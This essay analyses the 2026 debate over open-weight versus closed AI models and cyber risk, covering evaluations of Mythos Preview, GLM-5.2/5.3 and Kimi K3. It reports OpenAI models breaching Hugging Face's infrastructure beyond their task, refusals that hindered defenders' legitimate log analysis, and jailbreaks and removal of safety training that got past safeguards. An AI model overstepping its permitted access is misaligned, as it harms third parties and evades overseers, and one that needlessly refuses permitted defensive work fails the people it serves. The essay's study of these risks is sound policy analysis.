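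Others drew broader conclusions. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Andrew Ng, who teaches AI and has long supported open models, called the episode a clear example of how open models make defence easier (*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, 2026). He accepted that models should refuse some requests but accused closed developers of stoking fear to win favourable regulation. Willison was more cautious, writing that the restrictions on closed models might be making people less safe (*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026).

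These conclusions give too little weight to how the attack began. OpenAI's models broke into another company while most of their safeguards were off, and anyone who downloaded an equally capable model could run it the same way. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Someone running a private copy could leave out both protections.

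OpenAI's conduct also weakens the case for trusting closed developers. It controlled the models and the machines they ran on, and one of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. Yet its security staff did not connect its models to the attack until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The signatories' warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" was partly right in this case, since Hugging Face detected the attack but could not tell whose model was behind it.

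The case also gives less clear support to the demand for comparable ability. GLM-5.2 did not match the strongest closed models, and Hugging Face used it to read logs, not to find or exploit flaws. The company needed a competent model that would not refuse. A closed developer can supply one to people it has vetted, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme after the attack. If the company had already belonged to such a scheme, it might have avoided the refusals. It would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside firm, which it could avoid only by running a model on its own machines.

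### Whether wide access favours defenders

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants defenders to have the same capabilities as attackers. He told Forlini that open source is the fastest way to give those capabilities to everyone, "not just the biggest companies". He also argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. A defender who learns to recognise a method of attack can share that knowledge so that thousands of organisations can block it.

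Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he said that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The hospital may have old machines that it can't switch off to repair and no staff who can run a large model. Hugging Face had AI engineers and suitable hardware, so its success is weak evidence of how such a hospital would fare with the same weights.

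SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals worried SaferAI, but it also made the model useful to Hugging Face. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot restrict its use to defenders.

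In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei also doubted the letter's general claim. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more, and gave the example of a virus that someone could weaponise quickly but that would take years to defend against. The example doesn't settle the matter for hacking, because a software company can send out a patch overnight and nobody can do that with a cure. But it does show that the signatories can't assume openness alone gives defenders an advantage, since the outcome depends on how fast each side can act on a model's output.

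### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories also argue that many independent researchers can find weaknesses in an open model and help correct them. They compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and, they write, showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The Stimson Center similarly argues that a company that keeps its code secret has only its own staff to find flaws, while a large and varied community may find more.

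Suppose a volunteer reading the code of a popular program notices that it never checks the length of incoming messages, so a very long one can crash it. The volunteer sends the maintainers a two-line fix. They publish a new version, and everyone who installs it is safe from that flaw. Making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone will look hard enough. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that had been in public code for 27 years. But once the flaw was known, the maintainers could fix it for every user.

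Researchers cannot point to particular lines in a model that make it write ransomware when asked, so they have to study its behaviour. Open weights help because researchers can run as many tests as they can pay for, examine the calculations inside the model and retrain it to see what changes. SaferAI could complete its hacking test on the open model but not on the closed one. The signatories' claim that openness helps outsiders find problems is therefore well supported.

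The comparison with ordinary software fails when a model has a flaw that needs fixing. A developer can train a better version, but the old copies still work. Old versions of ordinary software stay in use too, but the owner of a computer with a flaw usually has a reason to update it. If a model's flaw is that it will help attack a hospital, the attacker would have to install the fix and has no reason to do so.

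The comparison works better for defects that harm the model's own users, such as bad medical advice, because those users want the corrected version and will download it. Outsiders can also build protective tools for anyone willing to use them. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

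The signatories are right that closed models are not safe by default. The Next Web reported that the research group Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for software that its maker can repair after the first accident, but for open weights it means waiting for proof of harm until after a release that nobody can reverse. Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release. The signatories also favour evaluation, but they don't say whether it should happen before release or what result should prevent one.

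### Concentrated power

A world that relies on a few closed models has single points of failure, parts whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. The signatories think this makes AI less secure. They also think it leaves a critical technology in too few hands, a concern that doesn't depend on whether open models are safer. The security argument has limits, because thousands of products may rely on one popular open model and share its weaknesses, with no central operator to correct them.

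The Stimson Center published its version of the argument on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still off the market. It argued that each new restriction on powerful models gives more control to a few companies and government agencies. When Fable 5 first went on sale, Anthropic told users when a safeguard had passed their request to a weaker model, unless it suspected them of distillation. Researchers objected to the hidden switches, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made them visible. The think tank similarly worried that government officials who can review models and restrict their export for safety could use the same powers to punish a company that displeases them. The government had recently clashed in public with Anthropic over the military use of Claude.

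The Stimson Center proposed that governments spend less effort on keeping models away from bad actors and more on making computer systems hard to attack, such as by patching faster. It noted that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But it conceded that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos", the first model of its kind. A government could do both, restricting a model for some months while paying for repairs, though both policies would draw on the same money and attention.

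In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a *Journal of Democracy* article, Alex Gladstein (2026) argues for open weights on behalf of people living under authoritarian governments. Gladstein trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation. The article describes a dissident planning the next day's protest on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which excludes billions of people. An open-weight model running on her laptop avoids both problems. Activists Gladstein has worked with have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating during internet shutdowns.

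Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Activists who rent a larger open model from a hosting company must again trust someone else's servers, though they can choose the company. They need privacy and a capable assistant but not one that can hack, so a limit on hacking ability alone might do them little harm. They would lose a great deal under a general ban on open models. Authoritarian governments can download the same models, but they can also build or buy other AI, while activists have fewer alternatives.

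Open weights spread the use of AI more widely than the power to create it. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and everyone else depends on them to keep publishing their models. Chinese companies currently publish the strongest open models. President Xi Jinping embraced openness in a speech in Shanghai a week before the letter. Lichtenberg saw this as a problem for an American campaign built on the same theme.

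Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face puts a site with more than 3 million models under the control of one chip company. Huang promised that the site would stay open to every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Gladstein recalled that when Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights might fade. Huang returned later that month.

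## The argument that releasing cyber-capable weights is a lasting risk

People who urge more caution start from the loss of control that the July letter's signatories admitted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made most of their case in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

### From controlled access to a permanent mistake

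The argument has six steps:

1. Some models materially help people who attack computer systems.
2. The developer of a closed model can limit that help, because it controls who uses the model and can watch what they do.
3. The developer gives up this control when it publishes the weights.
4. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are still there, but users can remove them.
5. Nobody can withdraw the copies.
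6. A developer that misjudges how dangerous a model is therefore cannot undo the mistake.

AISI concludes that publishing a model with strong hacking skills creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It limits this conclusion to models with dangerous abilities and lists benefits of open weights, including safety research that requires access to the weights, some of which AISI does itself. AISI has no model to sell, so readers who distrust Anthropic's motives don't have to rely on Anthropic for the argument.

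In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was most concerned with the loss of control. He wrote that most ideas about AI policy and safety assume a small number of companies running closed models, which makes it possible to intervene by screening requests or checking customers' identities. Publishing a model as strong as Kimi K3 would end that arrangement, and Clark contrasted the "controllable frontier" of closed models with a "lawless" open one. He also expected open release to bring many benefits, including a boom in new businesses. "Lawless" is too strong, because hacking with a downloaded model is still a crime, but no company can see the crime and cut off access to the model.

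Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", according to The Next Web. A criminal may get more use from a fairly strong model that never refuses than from the strongest model with good safeguards. Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", a position that would still allow it to publish everything else.

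All this matters only if the models help attackers. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two organizations judged that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In October the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,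 researchers say* (2026).

Even Lambert, the best-known critic of the alarm, accepts that such models help attackers to some degree. In early October he wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have clearly increased security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing risk rather than caused a step change. He thought GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level of ability, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed in the month after its release. Critical vulnerabilities then came to light in quick succession. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the size of the harm. Showing that the copies are permanent can't settle that, because a small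 risk may be worth taking even if it lasts.

### How well open models' safeguards held up

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports two kinds of test. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that required a working exploit for a known flaw and stated no bad intent. In the joint test, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations either. AISI said safeguards had barely hindered its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but the testers easily got past those refusals.

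Defenders need exploits too, so a model that writes them on request isn't necessarily badly made. But a model can respond only to what the user tells it, and an attacker can leave out the bad intent. The developer of a closed model can compensate by checking who the user is.

Z.ai planned something similar for GLM-5.3, offering the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported. One person they quoted knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai can enforce that restriction on its own service, but it is hard to see how it could enforce it on someone with a private copy.

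After Z.ai published the weights, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, but accepted that it could also help defenders. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the tests. However, CAISI and AISI, which have no such commercial interest, also found that recent open models put up little resistance to offensive work.

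CAISI tested the models with their trained refusals in place. Anyone who runs a private copy can remove those refusals, so CAISI called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found thousands of altered versions of other models on Hugging Face with every safeguard deliberately removed.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a test in which Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity. Two versions without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The safest models with intact safeguards were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so openness alone did not determine how a model behaved before anyone modified it.

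The same article notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse, and that nobody has publicly shown how well the newest and largest models would resist having their refusals removed. So the claim that users can remove trained refusals is well supported for the models people have tried it on, but less certain for a model of K3's size. This uncertainty matters less for hacking, because the recent open models refused few hacking requests to begin with.

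### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Dario Amodei answered the industry's letter in a statement for Anthropic on the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He denied that Anthropic wanted a ban and explained how open weights fit into two larger fears, which he ranked.

Amodei's greater fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He regards the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable of these threats, though not the only one. This danger does not depend on whether the weights are open. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

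The lesser of Amodei's two fears is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He wrote that open-weight models from any country "do potentially present a higher risk" here, because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them.

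Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He rejected banning American businesses from using them because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Lambert had made much the same objection two weeks earlier.

According to the statement, Anthropic wants three other measures. It wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. It also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that testing should establish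 whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that nobody should decide this in advance. The testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might agree to some of it because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

The statement doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. The developer of a closed model could add classifiers, limit access to vetted customers and try again, but the developer of an open model would have to make the weights themselves safe. Amodei mentioned promising research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies", but if no such method worked, a binding test would stop the developer from publishing the model. Critics who expect Amodei's proposals to stop some open releases are therefore probably right, even though he does not want to ban open models as a category.

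### Closed models leak too

People who argue for caution compare open weights with a closed model that its developer controls. Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in its first weeks cast doubt on that comparison. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a summary by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the members had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating.

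David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also assumed that China had already gained access, but he was guessing.

Supporters of restriction can reply that developers of closed models can recover from such failures. The reports describe people sending requests to a model on someone else's machines, not anyone copying its weights. Anthropic could cut off that access, leaving the group with only the answers it had already received. Developers can also repair a closed model after a jailbreak, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

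This is a good reply, but it depends on the developer noticing the problem. The Discord group reportedly had access for two weeks before the press revealed it, and still had access when the story came out. A skilled attacker could do a lot in two weeks, and any exploits the model had written would keep working until someone patched the flaws. The reply also fails if someone steals the weights. A stolen copy is as permanent as a published one, and defenders would not have the model. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous must therefore guard the weights as carefully as it screens customers.

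Publishing weights adds risk even if they might be stolen anyway. A thief may keep the weights private or use them only against a few targets, whereas publication gives them to everyone at once. How much risk publication adds depends on how many attackers can't break into an AI company but could run a downloaded model.

### How long the harm would last

The permanence of released weights also protects their benefits. AISI counts it as an advantage that a provider can't change or retire a model its users have already downloaded. Customers saw the value of this when they lost Fable 5 in June. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, argued that high-performing open models become more attractive as the American government and American companies tighten their restrictions.

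This objection is strongest in the case of defenders, who may need a model that is both good at hacking and permanently available. A hospital's security team may want to test its network with a model it can run on its own machines for as long as it likes. If the only model good enough comes from a company that may withdraw it, restriction disadvantages the people it is meant to protect.

Released weights can also remain available after they stop being dangerous. GPT-2's weights will be available forever, and nobody worries about them. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous as defenders repair those flaws and get better models of their own. In a hypothetical case, a model helps attackers do an extra $100 million of damage a month. If the model is closed and its developer switches it off after two months, the damage comes to $200 million. If the developer publishes the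 weights and defenders need three years to fix what the model can find, the damage at a constant rate comes to $3.6 billion, 18 times as much, before it ends.

How long the danger lasts depends on how quickly flaws are fixed. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, while a hospital scanner that nobody can update may be at risk for as long as it stays in use.

### Where to draw the line

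Dangerous abilities may be confined to a few fields, above all hacking and biology. That supports Lambert's objection to condemning open weights in general. The main advocates of caution agree with him about this. AISI writes about models with dangerous capabilities, Papadatos about dangerous capabilities, and Amodei about sufficiently capable models. *Guardrails Under Test* calls the release of open-weight models "potentially catastrophically irreversible", but it also counts open models among the most valuable developments in the field.

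Their argument therefore needs a threshold, a level of ability above which a developer should not publish weights without further protection. That threshold is hard to set because different tests can give different answers about the same model, as they did for K3. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. A threshold based on that result would have let Moonshot publish K3. But K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so a rule against publishing any model that can complete it would have blocked the release.

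A model can also cross the threshold after its release. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's coding and its ability to carry out long tasks entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights, so anyone with enough skill, data and computing power could have attempted something similar. Testers may also miss some of a model's capabilities. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. Both problems are reasons to set the threshold some way below the level testers consider dangerous, but a lower threshold would also catch more harmless models.

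American agencies had already begun to look for such a level. An executive order of 2 June 2026, which *Guardrails Under Test* quotes, told them to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to decide when a model should count as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy may stop developers from training their models to score just under the limit, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the limit is sensible.

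A developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one, which is a reason to start with a low threshold and raise it as evidence comes in. *Beyond the Binary* makes a similar case for tiered release, in which the developer chooses how widely to share each model based on its risks. Stephen Casper, a researcher on open-weight safety, argued in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that developers can meaningfully reduce the risks, so a threshold might also rise as their methods improve. But a low threshold is also risky, because governments don't always relax restrictions when the reason for them has gone, and Lambert feared that a first limit on open models would lead to others.

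The threshold would also have to depend on what other developers have published. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, withholding an equally capable American model would deny attackers very little.

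## Whether the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated or self-interested

The case for caution assumes that some models materially help attackers. In April 2026, most of the evidence that Mythos Preview was such a model came from Anthropic, which had built it and hoped to sell it. Critics accused the company of overstating the model's abilities and of gaining from the alarm. Gaining from the alarm doesn't prove that Anthropic exaggerated, since a drug company also profits from announcing that its drug works when the claim is true. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the documents that accompany a new model as advertising for customers and investors, but accepts that this does not make everything in them false.

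### What Anthropic claimed in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, set out Anthropic's evidence. One test used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, the models attacked about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview gained full control over what the program did next in ten cases, and Opus 4.6 in none. Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

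The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was less well supported. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated it from 198 of the model's reports that outside experts had checked. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues could not publish details of most flaws because the software's maintainers had yet to patch over 99% of them, and they admitted that this made some claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the withheld documents in April. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check that it matches its hash. A match can prove that Anthropic did not invent the finding later, but not that the flaw is serious.

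### Missing error rates and a missing sandbox

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not given a false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. Many false reports would make the tool a burden, since somebody has to read them all. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf also complained that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated tools, and that withholding the model prevented independent experts from checking its claims. Ajder, another specialist quoted there, thought the claims were substantial and did not regard the restriction as security theatre.

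Others made similar complaints. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* said the claim of "thousands" of flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, found no count of previously unknown flaws and no false-positive rate in Anthropic's 244-page document on the model's abilities and risks.

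In April, Anthropic gave a partial answer to whether the flaws Mythos reported were real. Most of its examples were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it shouldn't. A standard checking tool detects these errors when they happen, so the researchers could confirm a report by running the attack. They had not yet found a false positive in the video software FFmpeg. Later figures from Project Glasswing gave a fuller answer. According to a critical account by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer, the model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6% of those were real.

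If that rate held for all 6,202, about 5,600 would be real, so the April claim of thousands was probably right. The rate may not hold, because nothing shows that the checked reports were a random sample. Khlaaf's objection was still fair when she made it, because Anthropic was asking the public to accept a number it could not yet support. The lack of a comparison with older tools turned out to matter more than the error rate.

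The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote a day after the announcement that "we were played". His article *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* argued that Anthropic had made the Firefox test too easy, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. The test had left out the browser's sandbox, a sealed compartment for running web code that is meant to keep a successful attack away from the rest of the computer. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, added an observation from Philo Groves, one of the researchers Marcus had cited, that the exploit built on flaws Opus had already found.

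Both points are correct, and they limit what the Firefox result can show about attacks on ordinary users. They matter less for the comparison between models, because Opus 4.6 was tested under the same easy conditions and succeeded only twice. Anthropic also reported a separate browser exploit that linked four flaws and did escape the sandbox, but it published too little detail for outsiders to check the claim.

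Newport argued more broadly that the abilities were not new. Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 found over 500 previously unknown flaws, and Newport called the rise in one benchmark score, from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos, solid incremental progress. That rise also means the failure rate roughly halved. Marcus did not dismiss the danger altogether, and called the demonstration proof that governments and companies needed to get their house in order.

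### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Much of the scepticism goes back to one experiment. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, took flaws that Anthropic had highlighted and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

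That flaw is in a function that copies a login credential from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking the credential's length. A longer credential overflows the space and can overwrite the program's instructions about what to do next. Fort gave each model the function, told it that the data came from the network and asked about security flaws. The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on a comparison that goes wrong when very large numbers wrap around. For that flaw, Fort told the models to consider wraparound, and only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of reasoning.

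Checking a single function for a flaw is much easier than searching a whole codebase, and a model may report a flaw because the question suggests there is one. When a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on the repaired code. Three of them raised a false alarm every time, and only one never did. He added the result to his article, which had already said that the experiments did not show open models discovering and exploiting such a flaw by themselves. The test also did not require the models to build an exploit. They described how one might work, but none proposed Mythos's method of delivering the attack in 15 separate pieces.

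People who cited the experiment often left these limits out. Several doubts about Mythos that seemed independent also came from one source, AISLE, which sells a system for finding flaws and gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Newport listed a remark by Hugging Face's chief executive and Fort's test as separate findings, until a reader pointed out that the executive had been describing Fort's test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), noted that Bruce Schneier advises AISLE and had relied mainly on its work when he called Mythos marketing hype.

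In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, ran a harder test. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. None produced a fully correct finding in eight attempts per file. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD file, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two attempts. When given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got that far every time, so much of their success came from having the search narrowed for them.

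In *System Over Model*, Fort took up the challenge of showing that software could narrow the search. His team wrote a simple program that sends every file to a cheap model, asks it to describe the file and then look for flaws, and has it re-examine each finding several times. With this program, the model with 3.6 billion active parameters found the FreeBSD flaw in the full file in two of three attempts and did not flag the repaired version in any of three. The team then scanned FreeBSD's whole kernel, about 35,000 files. The scan and the other tests together cost under $100. The scan produced hundreds of candidate flaws. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked candidates more closely and reported several bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Fort did not claim to have rediscovered the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

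In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar then repeated the FreeBSD search with two open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card, running AISLE's program over about 50 files. Both models missed the flaw at first but usually caught it on repeated runs. False alarms were the bigger problem. One run approved 30 findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw the researcher was looking for. Adding a step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 findings to five.

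These experiments put the small models closer to Mythos than the first critics of Fort's work did. Anthropic also narrowed the search, by ranking files and assigning each copy of Mythos a different one. But Mythos could also run the program to test suspected flaws, and could confirm that a flaw was real by building an exploit for it. The results from cheap models therefore weaken the claim that finding flaws required Mythos, but have little bearing on whether Mythos could exploit them.

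Results from real software also fit that reading. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, expected a long list of flaws from Mythos but got one minor flaw and four false positives. He called the campaign "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so little may have remained to find. But by the end of June AISLE had found six of 18 newly disclosed flaws in curl, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). If those flaws were in the code when Mythos scanned it, clean code does not fully explain the short list. The Firefox results point the other way, since Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April.

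### What outside testers measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview itself, so its results don't depend on Anthropic's account. In its main test, models had to attack a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. As in AISI's later test of Kimi K3, nobody was defending the network, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

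Then OpenAI released GPT-5.5. It solved 71.4% of the hardest of AISI's short, self-contained hacking problems, and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference is within the margin of error. In April AISI had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on its expert tasks, which is further from 68.6% than GPT-5.5's score is. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts.

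The AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished the attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second range based on an industrial control system. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, attributes much of the disagreement to this difference between versions. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, it notes, while Glasswing's members received the stronger one. Many of the first benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, because both scored near the maximum.

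Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a single scale. The stronger Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausibly three to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that on one benchmark of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Mythos reached the most serious outcome on 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

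Epoch AI was much less sure of Mythos's advantage in finding flaws. Companies using Mythos reported far more flaws in April and May, but Anthropic's usage credits had probably also paid for a much larger search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI thought the advantage was mostly that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. It concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just hype, and that wide access to them would force people to patch software much faster.

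Anthropic was right about Mythos's ability to build exploits. Its claims about finding vulnerabilities were less convincing, because it presented as a leap something that older models could partly do. In May 2026, Anthropic's own researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits had been a primary reason for the restricted release.

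### What GPT-5.5 meant for withholding one model

For attacks on small, undefended networks, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview delayed attackers by a few weeks. GPT-5.5 was on general sale within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and it was roughly as good as the early version of Mythos Preview at breaking into such networks. GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, but AISI's testers needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

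The restriction on Mythos still denied attackers the one ability GPT-5.5 lacked, reliable exploit-writing against hard targets. The Decoder therefore went too far in suggesting that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. But one company can't easily hold back even that ability for long. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, and AISI thinks such skills emerge from general progress in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If so, every company that improves its coding model is moving toward the same skills. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* concluded that cyber risk may rise even when no developer aims at it.

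A policy of withholding dangerous models would have to cover every company close to the frontier, because the benefit of covering only one shrinks each time a rival releases a model. The US government moved toward such a policy in late June, when it asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only as a limited preview, Axios reported.

### Who gained from the alarm

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had a restricted release of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the newsletter Resilient Cyber described as a response to Anthropic. OpenAI restricted only this version, which refused fewer requests, and sold its general model to everyone, while Anthropic at first withheld its whole model. In June Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement as OpenAI, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few partners.

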